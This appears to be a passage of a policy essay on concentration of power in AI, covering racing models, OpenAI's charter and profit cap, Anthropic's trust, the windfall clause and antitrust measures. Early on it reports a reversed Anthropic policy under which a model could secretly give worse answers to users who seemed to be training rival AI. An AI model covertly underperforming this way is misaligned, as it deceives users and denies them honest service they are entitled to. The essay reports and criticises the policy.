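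Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, made the opposite case in July 2026 in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, but he objects that private companies now decide who may work on frontier AI and what research they may do. His main example is an Anthropic policy that could secretly make its model's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski thinks the real problem was that the company had assumed the decision was its own to make. He thinks companies that control access start to govern the technology, and that their good intentions can't replace a governance system.

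All companies set conditions for using their products, so the example alone doesn't show that Anthropic is acting as a government. That depends on whether the people it turns away can use another supplier. A researcher who can choose among five equally good models loses little if one company refuses, but for a researcher who depends on a single supplier, that company is in effect a regulator whose decisions can't be appealed. Secrecy makes this worse, because users can't complain or change suppliers if they don't know that a company has degraded their answers.

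Konwinski also argues that concentration harms safety. Medicine and aviation became safer because many people could look for mistakes and challenge assumptions. He wants an open research commons with enough computing power for independent scientists to work near the frontier. Such a commons could expose errors that a closed company missed, but it might also give more people access to dangerous capabilities.

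Openness could also slow a race. In Gan's model, if every lab publishes its findings immediately, none can get ahead, and the labs slow to the pace of the common rule without merging. In practice, labs publish with delays and keep some results private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Still, the result shows that reducing the number of developers is not the only way to weaken a race.

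An invented example shows why models of racing can't settle how many developers are best. Suppose a single project has a 10% chance of causing an accidental catastrophe and, if it doesn't, a 15% chance that the people in charge seize power. With four projects, the chance of an accident doubles to 20%, but the chance of a seizure falls to 2%. The total risk is 23.5% with one project (1 − 0.90 × 0.85) and 21.6% with four (1 − 0.80 × 0.98), so four projects are slightly safer. If better oversight cut the single project's chance of a seizure from 15% to 10%, its total risk would fall to 19%, making one project safer than four. Nobody has reliable estimates of these numbers, but a model that leaves out the seizure of power will almost always make fewer developers look safer.

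### When many services share one model

A dominant AI model can also become a single point of failure. Suppose 100 hospitals each use AI to schedule operations, and each system has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the systems fail independently, about one hospital has trouble each day and can send patients to its neighbours. If all 100 use the same model, the average number of failures is the same, but on about one day in a hundred every system fails at once and patients have nowhere to go.

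Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. An attacker could also exploit a hidden flaw in an AI model everywhere the model is used on the same day. Grey and Segerie include such cascading failures among the risks that no single company intends.

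AI systems can share weaknesses even when no company has a large market share. Five competing developers may train their models on similar data with similar methods, or on each other's answers, and end up with the same weaknesses. Several hundred applications may also run on one open-weight model. The number of companies is therefore a poor measure of how many independent systems a society has. One advantage of sharing a model is that its developer can fix a flaw for everyone at once, at least when the developer runs the model itself.

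Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that companies seeking the advantage of being first may release AI too early, and that this becomes more likely as their technologies grow more alike. But companies can also delay their releases to learn from a rival's experience.

### How much the success measure adds

States could race even if companies had no interest in market share. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) assumes that the motive for such a race is fear that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage, not a wish for supremacy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. Ideology can also drive a company to race, as the early fear of Google among OpenAI's founders shows. In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, a team that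 thinks its rival's victory would be a disaster has an enmity of 1, regardless of what its investors want.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) offers a way to think about how these motives combine. In its model, two countries each choose between racing and a moratorium. A country that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The table gives a country's expected result if the two are equally strong. It uses two numbers assumed for this example: a country that races alone wins 80% of the time, and a catastrophe costs 1.

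| Own choice | Rival's choice | Result if W = 0.5 | Result if W = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Race | Pause | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Pause | Race | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Race | Race | 0.49 | 0.28 |

When W is 1, the countries face a prisoners' dilemma, because each does better by racing, whatever its rival does. When W is 0.5, a country does best to pause if it trusts its rival to pause, and to race otherwise. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that countries face a prisoners' dilemma, arguing that the gains from racing may be overestimated and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

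The same reasoning applies to companies. In this example, a mutual pause can hold only if W is below 0.8. If fear and ordinary profit already put W at 0.95, the companies would race whether or not investors rewarded dominance. If those motives put W at 0.3 and the success measure adds 0.2, a pause is still possible. The measure changes the outcome only when the other motives have already brought W close to 0.8, for instance if it raises W from 0.7 to 0.9.

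Gan's estimates can't show where real companies are, because the prize in his model is commercial leadership, which a company would want for its profits even if it cared nothing about rank. The pricing experiments suggest that some people will give up money to finish ahead of a rival, so the desire for rank is probably an extra motive. Measuring success by dominance can also affect the race less directly, because investors who hope to own the winner may fund several developers that would not otherwise exist. In most of these models, more developers mean more risk.

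Companies could reveal their motives by how they respond to an agreement that slows every developer equally and that outsiders can verify. A company that races only because it fears a worse winner would have good reason to sign, while one that wants to dominate would have good reason to refuse if it were behind, since the agreement might preserve its rivals' lead.

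## Company structures and laws meant to change the reward

A developer can give up part of the winner's reward in advance to show that there are limits to what it will do to become dominant. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried this, through public promises and unusual legal structures. Governments can also reduce the reward by blocking mergers, making companies open closed products to rivals, or taxing very large profits.

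### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In 2018, OpenAI adopted a charter that defines success without requiring the company to build AGI first. Under the charter, OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The terms would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

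In the racing model by Armstrong and his colleagues, a team that meant this promise would feel no enmity toward a careful rival and would have no reason to cut safety to beat it. But nobody outside OpenAI can enforce the promise, and OpenAI's leaders judge whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to success. If they put the rival's chance of success at 45% and outside forecasters put it at 60%, OpenAI keeps competing. The charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, which gives its leaders a respectable reason to continue.

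OpenAI has not stepped aside for anyone. Anthropic is an obvious candidate because it describes safety as its purpose and now earns more than OpenAI, but higher revenue does not show that it is close to AGI. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI left the promise to step aside out of the new principles it published in April 2026. Altman wrote that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things. He proposed sharing the technology widely, as do the new principles. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company had not formally withdrawn the promise. OpenAI undertook in the new principles to be open about when, how and why its operating principles change, and it could start by explaining why it left out the promise.

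### The cap on investors' profits

When OpenAI began taking investors' money in 2019, it limited what they could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explains that without a limit, the company might try to capture ever more value and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous.

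Suppose an investor paid $10 million for a stake, so the cap on the investor's return is $1 billion. The company can follow a careful plan that would make it one of several successful developers, or an aggressive plan that would give it the whole market if it worked. Either plan leaves the stake worthless if it fails.

| Plan | Chance of success | Stake if it succeeds | Expected value without the cap | Expected value with the cap |
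|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50% | $800m | $400m | $400m |
| All-out | 10% | $10bn | $1bn | $100m |

The cap changes the investor's preference from the all-out plan to the careful one, because it removes nine-tenths of the value of total victory without reducing the value of ordinary success.

A cap works only if it is low compared with what the winner could earn. Benchmark made more than 600 times its money on Uber, but very few investments return that much, and the venture fund in the earlier example needed only 52 times its stake. For large investors, the cap allows enormous profits. At 100 times the investment, someone who put in $10 billion could take out $1 trillion before the cap applied, though OpenAI said it expected lower multiples for later rounds. The Economist reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would raise a cap of 100 times to more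 than 600 times within a decade.

The cap also affected only the investors. OpenAI's leaders could still want to dominate the market completely, either to fund the non-profit or to control the technology themselves.

In May 2025 Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong ones. Competition among many strong developers would keep most returns below the cap, so keeping it would have cost investors little, yet they clearly wanted it gone. SoftBank led a $40 billion funding round that year that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by December. Investors had other complaints about the old structure, including its complexity, so the cap may not have been their main target.

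### What OpenAI's foundation owns and controls

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors have to weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. It replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and holds 26% of it, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

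To illustrate how this changed the reward, suppose that the old caps would have let investors and employees take out $2 trillion in total before the non-profit received anything, and that the foundation's stake stays at 26%. The amounts are in trillions of dollars.

| Eventual value of OpenAI | Non-profit under the cap | Foundation with 26% | Others under the cap | Others with 74% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
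| 1 | 0 | 0.26 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 18 | 5.2 | 2 | 14.8 |

The foundation does better under the new structure if OpenAI is moderately successful. If OpenAI dominates the economy, which is the outcome OpenAI designed the cap for, most of the money goes to private shareholders. The foundation also received a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would narrow the gap. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company dropped the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured.

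Control of OpenAI is different because an outsider, California's attorney general, can now enforce part of the arrangement. OpenAI signed a memorandum with the attorney general under which the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The attorney general can take OpenAI to court, unlike a member of the public who thinks the company has broken its charter.

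Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks this protects the public better than earlier plans, which would have left the non-profit mostly handing out grants. She worries because many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly dealt with this overlap. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. But under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a delegate normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so to stop a release the committee has to overrule a decision already made.

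OpenAI's directors have used their strongest power once, when they fired Altman on 17 November 2023. Four days later he was back and most of them were on their way out. An independent review found that they had acted because trust had broken down and not because of safety concerns, so the episode did not test the charter. It did test the board's power, because nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and the directors could not run the company without them. A committee that halted a very profitable release might face the same problem.

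### Anthropic's trust after the listing

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1* (2026) lists three things its directors must balance: shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the company's stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty protects directors who turn down a profit for the sake of the mission, but does little to force them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone harmed by an Anthropic model might sue on other grounds but could not enforce the mission.

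Anthropic therefore added a body to choose directors who would take the mission seriously. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Under the original design, described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trustees would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three.

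Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust now elects four of seven directors, a right it gained in February 2026 and kept after the November listing. Shareholders elect the other three in the general vote, which the founders control. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely.

The trust's four-to-three board majority is weaker than it looks. For one designated seat, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's nominee and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, sits on the committee. Nasdaq would normally require independent directors there,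 but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, so Amodei can serve.

If employees sided with the founders and the designated seat stayed empty, the trust's directors and the others would have three votes each. The votes were already equal in October, because the trust had filled only three of its four seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the company's charter at the time let the chief executive break ties. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees may well defend the mission, since many joined because of it, but they also own shares that gain value as the company grows.

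Accounts of what the trust can do differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes it as able to stop company decisions, but Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the prospectus denies it any authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts could be right if the trust acts through its directors. Before the listing, according to loops, Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gave the trust's directors time to object. Ordinary releases may not involve such a step. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, had not seen any explicit rule that sends those decisions to the board.

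The structure protects Anthropic from impatient shareholders. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. The structure offers less protection from the need to pay suppliers. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the year after 30 September 2026, slightly more than its annualised third-quarter revenue. The company expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, so it could survive a bad year without abandoning its principles. But its commitments total roughly $900 billion, and a trustee who wanted to hold back a profitable model for long would have to explain how Anthropic would pay for them.

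Shielding a company from investors can also leave its leaders accountable to nobody. *Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025) criticizes technology companies in general for this. Mark Zuckerberg holds over 60% of the votes at Meta, and Texas now lets companies block lawsuits by all but very large shareholders. Anthropic's founders have less freedom than Zuckerberg because trustees choose most of the directors. But the public doesn't choose the trustees, and the founders helped select the first ones.

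### Promising away a windfall

OpenAI's cap and Anthropic's trust each bind one company. In *The Windfall Clause*, published in 2020 by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a commitment that every developer could sign. A company would promise to give away part of any profit so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce it. The threshold is a share of world output, so it grows with the economy.

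Suppose the clause takes 20% of annual profit above 1% of world output. With output at $110 trillion, the threshold is $1.1 trillion. A company that earned $2 trillion would give away 20% of the $900 billion above the threshold, or $180 billion. Anthropic would owe nothing even if it earned the $70 billion a year that its first-day valuation seems to imply.

A company that considers such profits unlikely expects to give up almost nothing by signing, so agreement is easier to reach now than after one has won. For the same reason, the clause barely changes what a developer does this year. It is better suited to sharing the gains than to slowing a race, because the winner in this example would still keep 91% of its profit, which leaves winning nearly as attractive.

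A signed clause would be a contract that a court could in principle enforce. But a company might move its profits to an affiliate that never signed, or spend the money on expansion before it counted as profit. A judge might also find it difficult to make a company pay if that company earned 2% of world output.

### Merger control and open access

Governments can change a company's reward without its consent. One way is merger control, which can stop companies from gaining dominance through acquisitions. Its main test in AI is now Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the platform where developers share open-weight models. Bologa reports that the US Department of Justice is asking whether the deal could close off an important distribution channel to competitors or tie Hugging Face's users to Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open to other chipmakers. Ten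 civil society groups still want European authorities to investigate, because they worry that Europe could become dependent on American chips even if it escapes its dependence on American models.

Nvidia is buying Hugging Face for about 86 times its annual revenue of $150 million. Buyers pay such prices for a company's market position, but whether merger law applies often depends on turnover. The EU normally reviews a deal only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU. In 2024 the European Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of a smaller company, Run:ai, at Italy's request, and Nvidia argued in court that the Commission had no right to review it. A ruling due in December 2026 will affect how easily the Commission can review purchases like these.

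Other measures stop a dominant company from shutting rivals out. In September 2025, a US court barred Google from making exclusive distribution contracts for its Gemini app as well as for search, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. The court refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. The FTC is also reportedly investigating Arm, which licenses processor designs to other chip companies and has begun to compete with them in data centres.

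Interoperability rules require a company to let rival products work with its own. They make dominance less valuable because customers can leave without giving up everything connected to the product. In January 2026 the European Commission began specifying how Google must give other AI assistants access to the Android features that Gemini uses. The following month it told Meta it intended to order the company to readmit rival assistants to WhatsApp while it investigated whether excluding them was illegal. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

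The UK has similar powers under a law that took full effect in 2025. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) used it to give Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the CMA set rules of conduct without first proving a violation. The designation covers AI-written summaries of search results but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the CMA proposed letting publishers keep their work out of those summaries.

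The US lawsuit over Google's search business took nearly five years to produce a court order, and OpenAI went from market leader to second place in less time. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, therefore wants governments to act before the AI market settles, starting by increasing competition in computing power and keeping distribution channels open. But governments that act early may intervene in a market that would have stayed competitive anyway.

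### Why concentrated profits are easier to share

Breaking up a monopoly also removes profits that a government could have taxed. In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2025) asks how productive AI must become before the income it generates could fund large transfers to a country's people. That threshold depends on the share of the income the public collects, through taxes or by owning part of the companies. The table gives the productivity AI would need on automated work, as a multiple of the pre-AI level.

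| Public share of AI income | To fund transfers worth 11% of GDP | To fund transfers worth 5% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| About 15% (roughly the current US share) | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| About 33% | 3.2 | 1.9 |

Nayebi finds that raising the share of income collected from 15% to a third replaces a large amount of technical progress. Going from a third to full nationalisation helps less, especially if running AI safely is expensive. Concentration also makes transfers easier to fund, because a company with market power earns more profit to tax. But the transfers leave the exclusion, dependence and lock-in unchanged.

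For example, suppose a billion people value an AI service at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $1,000 a year, and serving them costs almost nothing.

| | Competition | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Price per year | about $0 | $500 |
| Users | 1 billion | 500 million |
| Benefit to users after paying | $500bn | $125bn |
| Profit | about $0 | $250bn |
| Revenue from a tax of one-third on profit | about $0 | $83bn |

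The monopoly gives the government $83 billion that it can share with everyone, including people who never use AI. But users lose $375 billion, and half of them lose the service. Even if the government distributed the entire profit, people would be $125 billion worse off in total than under competition.

A finance minister may still prefer the monopoly, since benefits to users don't appear in a budget. A government that relies on one company's profits to pay for pensions also has a reason to protect that company from rivals and regulators. The economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey, whom Bologa quotes, add that market power in AI raises the price of AI while displaced workers' wages fall. Transfers would have to make up for both the higher prices and the lower wages.

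Nayebi does not recommend monopoly. Governments could instead tax other income or own assets, as Singapore and Abu Dhabi do through public investment funds, and then open the market to competition without losing revenue. Nayebi assumes that AI creates no new kinds of work, so the model probably overstates how much help people would need.

### What these measures could cost

A smaller reward may attract less research. Suppose a project costs $1 billion and has a 10% chance of bringing in $12 billion. The expected gain is $200 million, so it is worth trying. A 30% tax on the $11 billion profit from success turns this into an expected loss of $130 million, so the project is no longer worth trying. This happens because the state taxes the profit without sharing the losses. If it also refunded 30% of the loss when the project failed, the expected gain would be $140 million and the project would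 go ahead. Large companies can often get close to this by deducting a failed project's costs from other profits, but a startup with one product can't.

Intervention can also release research that a dominant company has withheld. Corrigan notes that AT&T invented the answering machine and the speakerphone but kept them off the market because it feared they would hurt its existing business. Given this and the rise in patenting after the Bell breakup, the objection is weaker against measures that stop exclusion than against those that only take profits away.

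Safety rules can favour the companies they are meant to restrain. If tests and paperwork cost $50 million a year, OpenAI would spend about 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a startup with sales of $100 million would spend half. Lawmakers can exempt small developers. California partly did this in 2025, when its frontier AI law reserved the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The drawback is that a small company may one day train a dangerous model.

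Competition law can make it harder for companies to cooperate on safety. If three developers agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers would have to keep paying for the old ones, which a cartel would also want. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from an association of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids led to dangerous buildings. The Court held that a group of competitors may not decide that competition is bad for the public.

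Sharing test methods or warning each other about a flaw carries much less legal risk for companies than agreeing to slow down, because it doesn't reduce what anyone sells. EU law is more flexible and can allow an agreement whose benefits reach consumers. A law that requires every company to slow down is the safest option, since companies that obey a statute have not conspired. Developers who want such a law have a strong reason to help write it.

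### The bill Anthropic circulated in Congress

Anthropic did this in 2026. If Mowshowitz is right that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but slow down only if the whole industry does, its safety policy depends heavily on which laws Congress passes.

On 16 October Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, organisations that evaluate AI models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

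The test for blocking a model matters most. If officials thought a model had a 5% chance of contributing to a catastrophe within three years, almost anyone would call that risk unacceptable, but a judge might not call it imminent, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. A defender of the bill could answer that without this test, officials might block models for political reasons. Anthropic had grounds to fear this after its treatment by the Pentagon. Licensing evaluators would involve a similar trade-off, since it could keep out testers who are incompetent or too friendly to developers, but could also limit the work to a few large firms.

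Critics objected that the bill would restrain developers too little, so it doesn't fit the usual story in which a big company supports strict rules to burden small rivals. A high bar for blocking models would also help every frontier developer, including Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic may have been protecting its freedom to release products, or it may have been trying to find something a divided Congress would pass, and the draft alone isn't enough to tell which.

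Anthropic's public benefit status and its trust did not prevent the bill or require the company to publish it. Outsiders pushed Anthropic to revise the bill, which they could do only because somebody leaked the text.
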